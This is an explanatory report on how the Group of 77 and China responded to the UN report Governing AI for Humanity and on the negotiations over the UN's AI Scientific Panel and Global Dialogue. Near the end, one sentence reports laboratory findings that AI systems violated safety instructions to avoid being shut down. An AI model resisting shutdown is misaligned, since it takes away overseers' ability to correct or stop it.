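# The Group of 77 and China's response to the UN report Governing AI for Humanity

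## The report, the Group of 77, and first reactions up to September 2024

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres brought together 39 experts as the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body). The Advisory Body published an interim version of *Governing AI for Humanity*, its report on how countries could govern artificial intelligence (AI) together, that December and the final version on 19 September 2024. The report makes seven recommendations, including a scientific panel on AI, a regular policy dialogue, and a fund for countries that lack computing power, data and skills. Member states must agree before the UN can create such institutions, and more than 130 of them negotiate on development and technology as a single bloc, the Group of 77 and China (the Group).

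Governments took up two of the report's recommendations almost at once, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. They committed to both in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. They left the rules for the panel and the dialogue to later talks. The Group had taken part in discussions on the Compact since 2023 and had stated a position on AI before the Advisory Body existed, so much of its response to the report repeats demands it was already making.

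### The Group and its chair

Seventy-seven developing countries founded the Group on 15 June 1964, at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development in Geneva, according to *G77 & China*, a short history by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The Group has since grown to 134 members, about two-thirds of the UN's member states, but has kept its name. China supports the Group's positions but does not count itself a member, which is why joint statements are issued in the name of "the Group of 77 and China".

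According to the Group of 77's own account, the country in the chair acts as spokesman and coordinates the members' action, and the office rotates among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Cuba held it in 2023 and Uganda in 2024. When a Cuban third secretary or a Ugandan prime minister spoke on the Group's behalf in those years, they were speaking for the whole bloc rather than for one government. This gives members more influence, since UN negotiators usually look for consensus and can hardly claim it over the objection of two-thirds of the membership. It also gives small missions a voice in talks they could not staff alone.

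Members' diplomats negotiate the text of each statement before the chair delivers it. In February 2024 the Group of 77 (2024) asked the two ambassadors steering the Compact to leave enough time between drafts for states to coordinate, noting that small delegations have to draw on the expertise of many institutions at home. Agreed wording tends to be reused. Uganda, for example, repeated almost unchanged a sentence on AI governance that Cuba had read out two months earlier, in December 2023. The wording also has to suit governments with very different stakes. China and India have large AI industries, while many other members still lack reliable internet connections. That probably explains why the Group's statements of 2023 and 2024 kept to broad principles and seldom addressed the design of a particular institution. Members can still go further when they speak for themselves.

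### The Advisory Body and its seven recommendations

Guterres first proposed an advisory body on AI in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. When he formed it in 2023, he chose the members from government nominations and a public call for candidates, seeking a balance of region, gender, age and expertise. Carme Artigas and James Manyika chaired it. The members included Philip Thigo of Kenya, Nighat Dad of Pakistan, Estela Aranha of Brazil, Seydina Moussa Ndiaye of Senegal, and Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan of China, alongside people from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All served in a personal capacity. The final report records a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point in it.

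The interim report concentrated on seven functions that an international arrangement might perform, and ordered them by institutional "hardness". Horizon-scanning and building scientific consensus were at the soft end. Next came making different rules compatible and aligning them with international norms, mediating between standards and safety frameworks, easing the development and use of AI (for instance through liability rules and cross-border testing of models), and pooling data, computing power and talent for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. Reporting and peer review were near the hard end, and the hardest function was setting norms and holding actors to them.

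The Advisory Body then consulted widely. It received more than 250 written submissions, held specialist sessions with over 500 experts, and took part in more than 40 meetings with governments, UN agencies and others. Respondents largely accepted the need for the functions but balked at the hard ones. Monitoring, verification and enforcement would first require treaty obligations, they argued, and nobody had yet made the case for them. The Advisory Body's terms of reference had allowed it to propose a new international agency in detail. It decided against one, noting that member states had shown little appetite for an expensive new organisation, and recommended a set of lighter arrangements:

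1. An international scientific panel on AI: independent experts who would issue an annual survey of capabilities, opportunities and risks, quarterly digests, and ad hoc reports on emerging issues.
2. A policy dialogue on AI governance: twice-yearly meetings of governments and other participants on the margins of existing UN gatherings.
3. An AI standards exchange: a register of definitions and technical standards, with a forum to evaluate them and find gaps.
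4. A capacity development network: UN-affiliated centres offering training, expertise, computing power and data.
5. A global fund for AI: money and in-kind contributions from public and private sources, under an independent governance structure.
6. A global AI data framework: common definitions, principles and model agreements for the data on which developers train AI systems.
7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat: a small staff reporting to the Secretary-General and supporting the other six.

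Thus only the softer items on the interim list became institutions. The Advisory Body kept the idea of an agency in reserve in case the risks became more serious and more concentrated. It named possible triggers, such as the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, and left any decision to member states.

### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

The report's best-known finding concerns which governments had taken part in AI governance. The Advisory Body took seven initiatives from outside the UN and counted the governments that had endorsed each. These were two sets of AI principles from 2019, one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, a body of mostly rich countries) and one from the G20; the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention; a 2022 declaration of the Global Partnership on AI; a 2023 statement by G7 ministers;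 and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Belonging to the European Union or the African Union did not count as taking part.

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. Another 118 countries had joined none.

| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
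| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

This result depends partly on the choice of sample. The seven countries are the G7, and no other country could have scored seven out of seven because only G7 members could join the G7 ministers' statement. The figure of 118 depends less on the sample. It would be the same without the G7 statement, since every G7 member had also joined other initiatives. All but one of the 118 countries are in the three regions among which the Group rotates its chair. The sample leaves out the texts in which all these countries had a part, namely a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. The count therefore measures exclusion from the smaller forums, where governments were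 writing most of the new principles.

The Advisory Body objected to this pattern as both unfair and ineffective. It argued that more people should have a meaningful part in decisions about AI because AI affects everyone, and that rules covering only some countries cannot prevent a race to the bottom on safety or deal with an incident whose causes lie in several jurisdictions. It also argued that the absence of some countries affects which subjects are discussed. Its examples of subjects the main initiatives had neglected were access to computing power, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in armed conflict. It conceded that small groups make sense early on, while governments are still experimenting. Some of the groups accept new adherents, but the Advisory Body doubted that this would bring in enough countries quickly enough.

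### The Group's demands, May 2023 to May 2024

The Group had raised the same problem well before these figures appeared. On 25 May 2023, at a consultation on AI in preparation for the Compact, a Cuban diplomat speaking for the Group of 77 (2023) said that the Compact could explore norms, principles and regulatory standards for using AI to speed up sustainable development, with developing countries taking an effective part. He also suggested an international technology framework to give those countries preferential access to advanced technologies and to end "discriminatory restrictions". He warned of a wider digital divide but did not mention harm from the AI systems themselves, a subject that dominated much discussion in rich countries that spring.

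In September 2023 Cuba hosted a summit of the Group in Havana on the role of science, technology and innovation in development. By December the Group's language on AI governance had become more pointed. On 11 December, in talks on the science and technology chapter of the Pact for the Future, the Group of 77 (2023) called for the "full and equal participation of all countries" in drawing up or deciding on "recommendations for the international governance of artificial intelligence". The second phrase also appears word for word in the Advisory Body's terms of reference. The Group did not name the Advisory Body, and the match may be accidental, but the statement makes good sense as a comment on it, because the body's few dozen experts were then finishing an interim report with such recommendations and governments had no vote on the text.

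The Advisory Body included members from the South. A Kenyan or Brazilian member could raise problems that a panel of Europeans and Americans might miss, and could follow the evidence without taking instructions from a government, as a diplomat must. But these members did not represent their governments, which had not negotiated the report and were free to ignore it. The Group wanted governments to negotiate the text themselves, with the power to amend or refuse it. The Advisory Body's list of consultations for 2024 includes three sessions for all member states and one with the Latin American and Caribbean group, but none with the Group of 77 as such.

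An open search for expertise can still favour the countries where most experts live. Of the 348 experts who answered the Advisory Body's survey on AI risks, half were nationals of countries in the Western European and Others group, which has 29 of the UN's 193 members, and 57 per cent lived in those countries. Giving seats to governments does not guarantee broad representation either, because a delegation may not speak for the poorer or less powerful communities in its country. Participants in the consultations asked the Advisory Body how it would make sure that marginalised groups were represented.

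The Group also saw access to technology and skills as necessary for participation. In its December statement, it called technology transfer "on favorable terms" and help with skills vitally important if any AI framework was to take account of developing countries' needs. Technology transfer here means the supply of equipment, know-how and rights of use from richer to poorer countries. Governments have long disagreed about it at the UN. Developed countries usually insist that transfer be voluntary and on mutually agreed terms, since private companies own most of the technology. The Group complained that the outline of the chapter placed more qualifications on technology transfer than governments had accepted in the 2030 Agenda, the 2015 agreement containing the Sustainable Development Goals, and called this unacceptable.

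The Group's heads of state and government met in Kampala on 21 and 22 January 2024. In paragraph 104 of the Group of 77's *Third South Summit Outcome Document* (2024), they urged the creation of conditions for affordable and reliable connectivity and, in the same sentence, for "ethical, reliable, and more equitable development, access and use of artificial intelligence". They were treating AI as a further stage of the digital divide. In neighbouring paragraphs, the leaders repeated the call for preferential access to technology, noted that no multilaterally agreed approach to data governance existed, and wanted all countries to participate equally in the response. They also rejected technological monopolies and said that states dominant in information technology should not use that position to contain the development of others. One can read this as a criticism of American export controls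 on advanced chips, although the leaders named neither chips nor any country.

When negotiations on the Compact began on 12 February 2024, Uganda, which now chaired the Group, repeated the December sentence on full and equal participation and added the "leading role of the UN". The addition follows from the demand for participation, because the UN is the one forum where every member of the Group already has a seat and where together they form a majority. The Group of 77 welcomed contributions from companies and civil society but insisted that the process stay "Member State driven". It also protested that the paper summarising the previous year's discussions had left out technology transfer, despite the Group's repeated requests.

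On 29 February the Group of 77 (2024) made its clearest direct comment on the Advisory Body's work, saying that the body's final report "could include important recommendations that would potentially feed into" the Compact. The Group also asked why the Compact's outline had only a placeholder under AI. It considered other ongoing discussions, including those on a General Assembly resolution about AI, to be preliminary and said they should not pre-empt the Compact. It wanted the AI section to highlight inclusive and equal participation by all countries, a leading UN role, capacity-building, and the transfer of technology and knowledge.

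This was a cautious welcome. The Group could not endorse the final report, which did not yet exist, and it offered no opinion on the interim report, which the Advisory Body had presented to member states on 12 January. The Group treated the experts as a source of material for a negotiation among governments, and the two conditional verbs left governments free to use the material or not. In the same statement, the Group asked what part non-governmental participants would have in the coming months.

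By 16 May the ambassadors had cut the draft Compact from more than 70 pages to 13. The Group of 77 (2024) praised the cut and found several of its concerns in the new text, but reserved judgement until it had examined the draft more closely. Its short reply did not mention AI.

### Nine days in September

The Advisory Body had seen the Compact as an opportunity to create AI institutions in which all countries could take part. The Group had suggested in February that negotiators draw on the final report. They had little time to do so, because the Advisory Body published it on 19 September, three days before governments adopted the Compact. The ideas for the panel and the dialogue more likely reached negotiators through the interim report, which emphasised scientific consensus, and through the Advisory Body's briefings to member states between January and April.

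Uganda's prime minister, Robinah Nabbanja, spoke for the Group of 77 (2024) on 22 September at the Summit of the Future, the meeting that adopted the Pact and the Compact. She named two results of the Compact: an annual global dialogue on AI governance under UN auspices, and a process towards international arrangements for data governance. She did not mention the scientific panel or the Advisory Body. The choice fits the Group's priorities, since governments would take part directly in the dialogue and the data talks, whereas experts would write the panel's reports. But she had to cover the whole Pact, from debt to climate finance, and gave the Compact only one sentence, so the omission does not show that the Group opposed the panel.

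The foreign ministers met five days later. The Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), adopted on 27 September, has 407 paragraphs, none of which refers to the Advisory Body or its report. The ministers discussed AI mainly in the paragraphs on digital cooperation, where they listed it among the unresolved issues, called for a global framework on data that would share "monetary and non-monetary benefits" with developing countries, and counted openly available AI models among the digital public goods that need protection from monopolies. They also welcomed a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building that China had introduced that summer.

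The ministers probably said nothing about the report because it was only eight days old and at least part of their declaration was out of date. In paragraph 61 they "looked forward to the development of a global digital compact", five days after the Compact's adoption, in words close to those of the Kampala summit in January. Diplomats had evidently drafted at least this part of the declaration before the Summit of the Future and had not updated it.

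The ministers were more definite about the substance of AI governance, and in paragraph 57 they asked for the meaningful participation of developing countries in "decision making and norm setting", with the UN at the centre. The Advisory Body had proposed a weaker arrangement, a policy dialogue in which governments would share good practice, report serious AI incidents voluntarily and discuss the scientific panel's findings, but would not negotiate rules.

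## The scientific panel: a body of governments or a body of experts

After adopting the Compact, governments still had to settle who would sit on the scientific panel, who would choose the members and how often they would report. The Advisory Body had recommended independent experts. In February 2025 the Group proposed instead that governments form the panel and scientists do the research in working groups under them.

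### Two designs for a panel

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence suggested that the panel start with 30 to 50 unpaid members, who would serve in a personal capacity for an initial three to five years. Governments could nominate candidates and individuals could nominate themselves, much as they had for the Advisory Body itself. Members would meet mostly online, form thematic working groups, and collect and explain existing research more than conduct their own. A steering committee would set the research agenda, but the panel would reach its findings independently. The Advisory Body cited several precedents, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but thought none suited AI well enough to copy directly.

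The Group wanted the panel to follow the IPCC's model much more closely. Two UN bodies founded the IPCC in 1988 to assess research on climate change, and its members are governments. In plenary meetings they agree on the scope of each report and elect a bureau of scientists to steer the work. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, the bureau selects from the nominees, and the authors review published research without pay. Governments and outside experts comment on the drafts. At the end, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line with the authors until everyone agrees on the wording. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying report, but delegates can hold out for softer or vaguer language.

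On 19 February 2025 Iraq, which then chaired the Group of 77, presented the group's proposal for the panel to the co-facilitators, the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, who were drafting the rules. The panel would have a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by member states with equitable geographical representation, and an executive or steering committee. Independent scientists would contribute to working groups after a nomination and review process like the IPCC's.

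The two plans differed in structure, but the Group's list of publications was almost the same as the Advisory Body's. Both included an annual report, and both used the phrase "quarterly thematic research digests". The Group's "special reports on emerging AI trends" correspond to the Advisory Body's ad hoc reports on emerging issues. The Group did not cite the final report, but its negotiators had very probably worked from it. They made two substantive changes. They left open the possibility of long-term reports, and they dropped the Advisory Body's restriction of the digests to ways AI could help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals. The Group's suggested topics still leaned towards development, with five under opportunities, two under governance and one, "potential risks of emerging systems", under risks.

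The Group also wanted the panel to be able to commission studies where knowledge was lacking, particularly for developing countries. This would go beyond the role of the IPCC, which assesses existing research. Commissioning studies could help because a panel that only summarises published work inherits its gaps. If few researchers have studied how AI affects farm labour in Malawi, for example, a summary of the literature will be of little use to Malawi's government. On 14 March the Group of 77 added a request for fellowships or training programmes, citing the IPCC's scholarships and similar schemes at the UN-backed panel on biodiversity. It hoped these would prepare more people from developing countries to take part.

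### Legitimacy, independence and speed

In the same March statement, the Group said it wanted governments inside the panel to achieve "a balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility". It believed this required several tiers, with defined roles for states and for scientists. The argument has some force, because a government that has helped choose a panel's leaders and subjects will find it harder to dismiss the results as the opinion of foreign experts. Elections would also have favoured the Group because of its majority.

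The co-facilitators had suggested in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 28 February, that a selection committee oversee an open search for independent experts. The Group "strongly" rejected the idea because, under its plan, states would elect the bureau and a separate merit-based process would choose the scientists. It also saw no need for a high-level review of the panel, which the co-facilitators had tied to governments' review of the Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Group did not explain this second objection, but in August it listed "continuity of the mechanisms" among its priorities, which suggests that it did not want to give opponents an early chance to close the panel.

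Other participants thought that governments should have less control. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, argued that a "purely state-led selection process" would be neither inclusive nor balanced, and complained that the Group's insistence on the primacy of member states left little space for anyone else. The European Union told the General Assembly that it had consistently given priority to the panel's scientific independence, according to *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United Nations' press account of the meeting that adopted the rules. When governments control such a panel, they can choose loyal experts and weaken findings that embarrass them before approving a text.

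Speed was also a difficulty. A full IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, whereas the co-facilitators wanted "timely and adaptive outputs" about a technology that changes within months. The Group itself asked for five publications a year, and a plenary of 193 governments could hardly have negotiated the wording of all of them.

The Group's answer was to have governments direct the panel and independent scientists supply the science. Whether that is enough depends on whether the plenary would have to approve the panel's reports, which the Group did not address in either statement. Requiring approval would have allowed governments to delay or dilute the findings. Without that requirement, the science would have been better protected from interference, but governments would have had less reason to feel bound by conclusions they had never accepted.

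In *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) looked for a compromise, drawing on experience with nuclear proliferation, civil aviation and climate change. Their *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council of 40 member states to provide political backing, and a separate committee of 15 to 20 technical experts and four expert working groups to handle the science.

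### Eight months of drafts

Iraq read out the Group's statements, but Kenya's diplomats negotiated for the Group. The negotiations went through three successive systems for choosing the panel's members.

The co-facilitators published the first draft, known as the zero draft, on 19 March. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary by a civil society project on digital governance, the Secretary-General would appoint an expert committee of 20 and the General Assembly would elect an advisory committee of 40. The Group had wanted the elected members to be in charge, but the draft gave them a supporting role. The expert committee would choose the research areas, set up the working groups and oversee everything the panel published.

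The first revision, of 15 May, came closer to the Group's plan. The co-facilitators merged the two committees into one panel of 40 and added a "Plenary on AI", a new General Assembly body where states would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). An appointment committee of 20 would select the panel's members. States would nominate and elect ten of the 20, and the Secretary-General would pick the rest. The revision would have given the Group the plenary it wanted, but only to discuss the experts' work, and it kept the kind of selection committee the Group had rejected.

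Both disappeared within three weeks. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), dated 4 June, provided for the Secretary-General to recommend a closed list of 40 names and the Assembly to appoint them. States and others could nominate candidates. Global Partners Digital reported that by 17 June the Group had declared that it could not support the current draft. Global Partners Digital also disliked the draft, but for the opposite reason, calling the new procedure more state-centric. The description "purely state-led" does not really fit the procedure, because the Secretary-General would decide which names reached the Assembly.

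The panel's research role shrank during the same months. In February the co-facilitators envisaged "targeted research on capacity-building gaps", close to the commissioned studies the Group wanted. By March the panel's task in the zero draft was to undertake analysis and identify such gaps (reproduced with comments by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), 2025). From May onwards the panel would only synthesise and analyse existing research.

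In the United Nations' third revision, of 24 June, the co-facilitators made several changes that favoured the Group's position. They added "balanced geographic representation", allowed no more than two members of the same nationality, and provided for updates to the Assembly up to twice a year instead of once. They also softened the review clause, replacing the requirement that the panel "shall be reviewed" alongside the Compact with a provision that the Assembly "may" consider whether to continue it. But in the fourth revision, of 17 July, they deleted the reference to state nominations and replaced the limit per nationality with a limit per employer or other affiliation.

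The final text restored the deleted provisions and kept the limit on affiliation. The UN General Assembly adopted it by consensus on 26 August 2025 as *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It is usually called the modalities resolution because "modalities" is the UN's word for a body's working rules.

### What the Group obtained

| | Advisory Body, September 2024 | The Group, February and March 2025 | Modalities resolution, August 2025 |
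|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | 30–50 independent experts | Plenary of governments; independent scientists in working groups | 40 independent experts |
| Selection | State nominations and self-nominations | States elect the bureau; merit-based choice of scientists | Open call and state nominations; Secretary-General recommends, Assembly appoints |
| Leadership | Steering committee | Bureau elected by states | Two Co-Chairs elected by the members, one from a developing country |
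| Publications | Annual report, quarterly digests, ad hoc reports | Annual report, quarterly digests, special reports | Annual report, and thematic briefs when the members see a need |
| New research | Not necessarily | Commissioned studies on gaps in knowledge | Existing research only |
| Duration | 3–5 years, with extension after a review | No high-level review | Three-year terms; Assembly may decide on continuation in its 2027–28 session |

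The Group lost on the central question. No government sits on the Scientific Panel, and governments can neither choose its leaders nor amend its reports, though they can question the Co-Chairs in the Assembly. The quarterly digests, which both the Group and the Advisory Body had wanted, became optional briefs. There are no fellowships, only an appeal to donors to help people from developing countries take part, for example by paying for travel.

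The Group did better on membership. The Assembly makes the appointments, whereas Guterres had chosen the Advisory Body himself. He must give "due consideration" to states' nominees, though he need not accept any of them. The cap of two members per nationality prevents the United States or China from filling a large part of the panel. Donors must make their contributions public, which meets the Group's request for transparent funding. The drafts do not show which delegation asked for which change, and other governments may have wanted some of the same changes. But state nominations returned to the text late, which fits a priority the Group named on the day of adoption, "meaningful participation in nomination processes".

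After the long negotiation, the Group of 77 said it was "pleased to join consensus" and thanked Kenya for its work. It added that nobody should mistake its "considerable flexibility" for a willingness to give up its core priorities, the first of which was capacity-building. It still wanted a "strong intergovernmental framework", one run by governments. It had dropped its plan for the panel but did not say that it now preferred the alternative.

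### The appointments of February 2026

The Secretary-General's open call drew more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The 40 people he chose for his list come from all five of the UN's regional groups. The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives their nationalities and posts.

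| UN regional group | Member states | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 10 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 |

Seventeen of the 40 members are nationals of countries in the Group and two are Chinese, together just under half. The Western group has 15 per cent of the UN's membership but 15 of the seats, so "balanced" representation did not mean seats in proportion to the number of states. The members from Egypt, Iran, Nigeria, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal all hold university posts in Europe or North America. They may know conditions in their home countries very well, but their appointments do less to strengthen research institutions there. The members later elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace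 laureate, as Co-Chairs.

The Assembly appointed the whole list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States, which had asked for the vote, voted against, as did Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The US representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, citing his links to a state-owned bank. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

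The Group was not unanimous, since Paraguay and Tunisia both belong to it. Another 72 states did not vote. Only about 60 UN member states are outside the Group, so at least a dozen of those 72 must have been members. But states often miss UN votes, and an absence does not necessarily mean disagreement.

Uruguay, which now chaired the Group of 77, told the Assembly that the Group supported the Secretary-General's list and regretted "that a vote has been called on such an important matter". The Group praised his effort to secure broad geographical representation and asked for impartial scientific advice that would help developing countries design their own policies. It had wanted a panel of governments a year earlier, but was now defending a panel of independent experts against a government that objected to the UN's having one.

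Iran and China also made their own statements. Iran's representative wanted the panel to hear from developing countries, and China's asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The United Kingdom focused more on procedure, urging the experts to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

### The Preliminary Report

The Co-Chairs described the contents of their first report to the Assembly before it came out. The UAE Mission to the UN, which endorsed the Group's joint statement at the meeting, asked whether the experts would cover disability, humanitarian work, and the energy and water that data centres use. Governments could press the experts to cover a subject, but the experts decided whether to cover it and what to conclude.

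The UN panel's experts published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* on 1 July 2026, less than five months after their appointment. They found that a few companies and countries control most of what it takes to build advanced AI. Of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, 75 per cent was in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 10 per cent elsewhere. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91 per cent of these models. At several stages of the supply chain, a single firm has at least 80 per cent of the world market, as the Dutch company ASML does in the most advanced machines for printing chips and Nvidia does in chip design.

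The panel also found that developers build and test their models in only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. It warned that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards. It cited the UN's trade and development body for the claim that 118 countries take no part in major AI governance discussions. That number matches the Advisory Body's 2024 count, so the claim probably repeats the earlier finding and should not count as new confirmation.

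At the Global Dialogue in Geneva the following week, the Group of 77 welcomed the report, saying it "confirms, through scientific evidence, many of the concerns consistently raised by developing countries". The group pointed to the concentration of computing power, data, models and expertise. It also took up the panel's argument that the divide is about more than access, and predicted that the next divide would concern "the capacity to shape technology".

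The evidence supports the Group on concentration, but the divide is not simply between rich and poor countries. China, the Group's partner, produced more than twice as many notable models as all other countries except the United States combined. According to the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The Group's statement endorses safe and trustworthy AI in general terms but omits much of what the panel wrote about risk. It does not mention the panel's findings that AI systems in laboratory tests had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that developers lack reliable methods for keeping highly autonomous systems under control.

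Research on the effects of AI comes mainly from high-income, English-language settings, and economic studies concentrate on advanced economies, large firms and formal employment. This finding bears directly on what the Group had failed to obtain, because the experts can point out the gap but have no mandate to commission the studies that would fill it.

The United Nations (2026) announced that the panel will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, expects the report to inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York that May. Four months later, the General Assembly opens the session in which governments may decide whether to continue the panel.

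## The policy dialogue: who takes part and what it produces

The Scientific Panel presents its findings to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments discuss them with companies, academics and civil society groups. The Group wanted governments to run the Dialogue and produce policy recommendations. The Assembly instead created a single meeting for governments and the other participants. The Dialogue's two chairs write a summary each year, and in 2027 governments are to look for points they can agree on.

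### Two portions or two tracks

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence suggested holding its twice-yearly dialogue in New York, Geneva and the global South, with one meeting focusing on opportunities and the other on risks. Governments would lead a discussion of national approaches in the first part of each session, and in the second they would draw on the expertise of "stakeholders", the UN's usual word for participants other than governments. Attendance could be open to every member state or, for more focused discussion, limited to a rotating group balanced by region. The Advisory Body thought it neither possible nor desirable for governments to regulate all aspects of AI together while their interests diverged so much.

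On 17 January 2025 the Group of 77 asked for inclusive participation on "a strong intergovernmental foundation", so that states' priorities would be central to the outcome. A month later it proposed two tracks. Governments would discuss regulation, voluntary commitments and standard-setting in one, while academics, companies and civil society would discuss technical and ethical questions in the other. The Dialogue would lead to policy recommendations, shared governance frameworks and mechanisms for cooperation. In March the Group added that an annual meeting should not move each year, because this could make it harder for developing countries to take part.

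The Advisory Body had also given governments and stakeholders different tasks. The Group's plan went further by separating governments from stakeholders and having governments work on standards and recommendations.

In their paper of 28 February, the co-facilitators accepted two tracks but called them "connected". The Group of 77 rejected that word, arguing that governments should lead the policy discussions while others supplied technical and ethical insights, and that any links between the tracks were still to be discussed. There is a case for separation, since officials may bargain more freely when the companies they might regulate are not in the room, and a large technology company can send more people to a meeting than many small countries can. But governments could then settle a policy without hearing from those companies, which hold much of the information regulators need, or from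 civil society groups, which may speak for people whose own governments ignore them.

The Group also objected to a passage in which the United Nations envisaged "combining existing meetings and fora", because it feared that the Dialogue would merely coordinate other UN work on AI. This objection was consistent with its request in February that the Dialogue align with key UN meetings, since meetings held alongside each other save delegates a journey but keep separate agendas. The Advisory Body had proposed only that the dialogue meet alongside other gatherings, so the Group was close to the report on this point. It differed from the report on location, because the Advisory Body had been willing to hold meetings in several cities.

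### What governments decided

The UN General Assembly decided in August 2025 that the Dialogue would meet once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments and stakeholders attend a plenary, which includes a high-level segment for governments, and thematic discussions follow. The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, who choose the main topics. The Dialogue does not cover military AI. Voluntary reporting of serious AI incidents, one of the four purposes the Advisory Body had proposed, is not on the list of subjects.

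The Group got neither separate tracks nor a settled location, but it did better on the Dialogue's subjects. The resolution commits the Dialogue to the Sustainable Development Goals and to closing digital divides, and it omits the proposal to combine existing meetings. In a June 2025 revision, the co-facilitators also expanded a reference to "capacity gaps" to cover access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills in developing countries, and added references to open-source software, open data and open AI models.

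Governments found it harder to settle what the Dialogue should produce. According to CADE, the zero draft of March 2025 provided only for a summary by the co-chairs. The May revision was much more ambitious. CADE reported that whenever the Dialogue met in New York, the co-chairs would first consult on a declaration on AI governance for the UN General Assembly to adopt. By 4 June the co-facilitators had replaced the declaration with a General Assembly chapter on AI governance in the review of the Global Digital Compact. Their next draft, on 24 June, called for a full General Assembly resolution on AI governance before that review.

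The fourth revision, dated 17 July, again provided for a declaration, which would feed into the Compact's review. The ambassadors in charge of that review would lead negotiations among governments on "common understandings on priority areas", and stakeholders could endorse the result. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) identified the declaration as the draft's main substantive change.

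In August governments kept the common understandings but removed the word "declaration" and changed "negotiations" to "consultations". They assigned the consultations to the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027. They also dropped the provision for stakeholders to endorse the result, so stakeholders can contribute ideas but only governments will decide what is agreed.

On the day of adoption, the Group of 77 said it had pressed for, among other things, "a clear outcome for the dialogue". It obtained a date, a subject and a government-run procedure, all of which the zero draft lacked, but not policy recommendations or governance frameworks. Governments are not obliged to reach agreement in 2027. If they fail, the Dialogue will produce only unnegotiated summaries written by two ambassadors.

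### Getting to the meeting and being heard

The president of the Assembly chose Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia to chair the first Dialogue. At their opening consultation, on 13 January 2026, the Group of 77 repeated a sentence it had used in January 2025, asking that an intergovernmental focus guide the Dialogue's format, location and participation. The resolution had already set the location and allowed stakeholders to take part.

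Some governments were less wary of stakeholders than this wording suggests. In February, Kenya, which had negotiated for the Group in 2025, co-hosted a meeting of diplomats and experts with South Korea and the United Kingdom. According to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), governments wanted stakeholder involvement to be a core feature of the Dialogue. Participants also called for hybrid consultations that officials could join from their capitals, and the co-chairs hoped to avoid plenaries made up only of speeches.

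In April the Group of 77 raised practical questions, starting with travel funding. It asked the co-chairs how donors had responded to the appeal in paragraph 11 of the resolution, which does not require anyone to contribute. It also thanked the co-chairs for trying to avoid simultaneous sessions, which small delegations cannot cover, and asked about interpretation and how speaking time would be allocated.

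Readers can compare the Group's requests and questions with the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) and with the UN's session notes and transcripts.

| The Group in April 2026 | Arrangements in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| No overlapping sessions | Thematic discussions in parallel pairs on both days |
| A longer government segment, not split in two | Two hours on Monday and 90 minutes on Tuesday |
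| More time with the Scientific Panel's experts | One hour for the presentation of their report |
| No recap session on the second morning | None scheduled |
| Will there be interpretation? | Six languages at the opening plenary |
| Will member states co-chair the thematic discussions? | Yes, each with a stakeholder |

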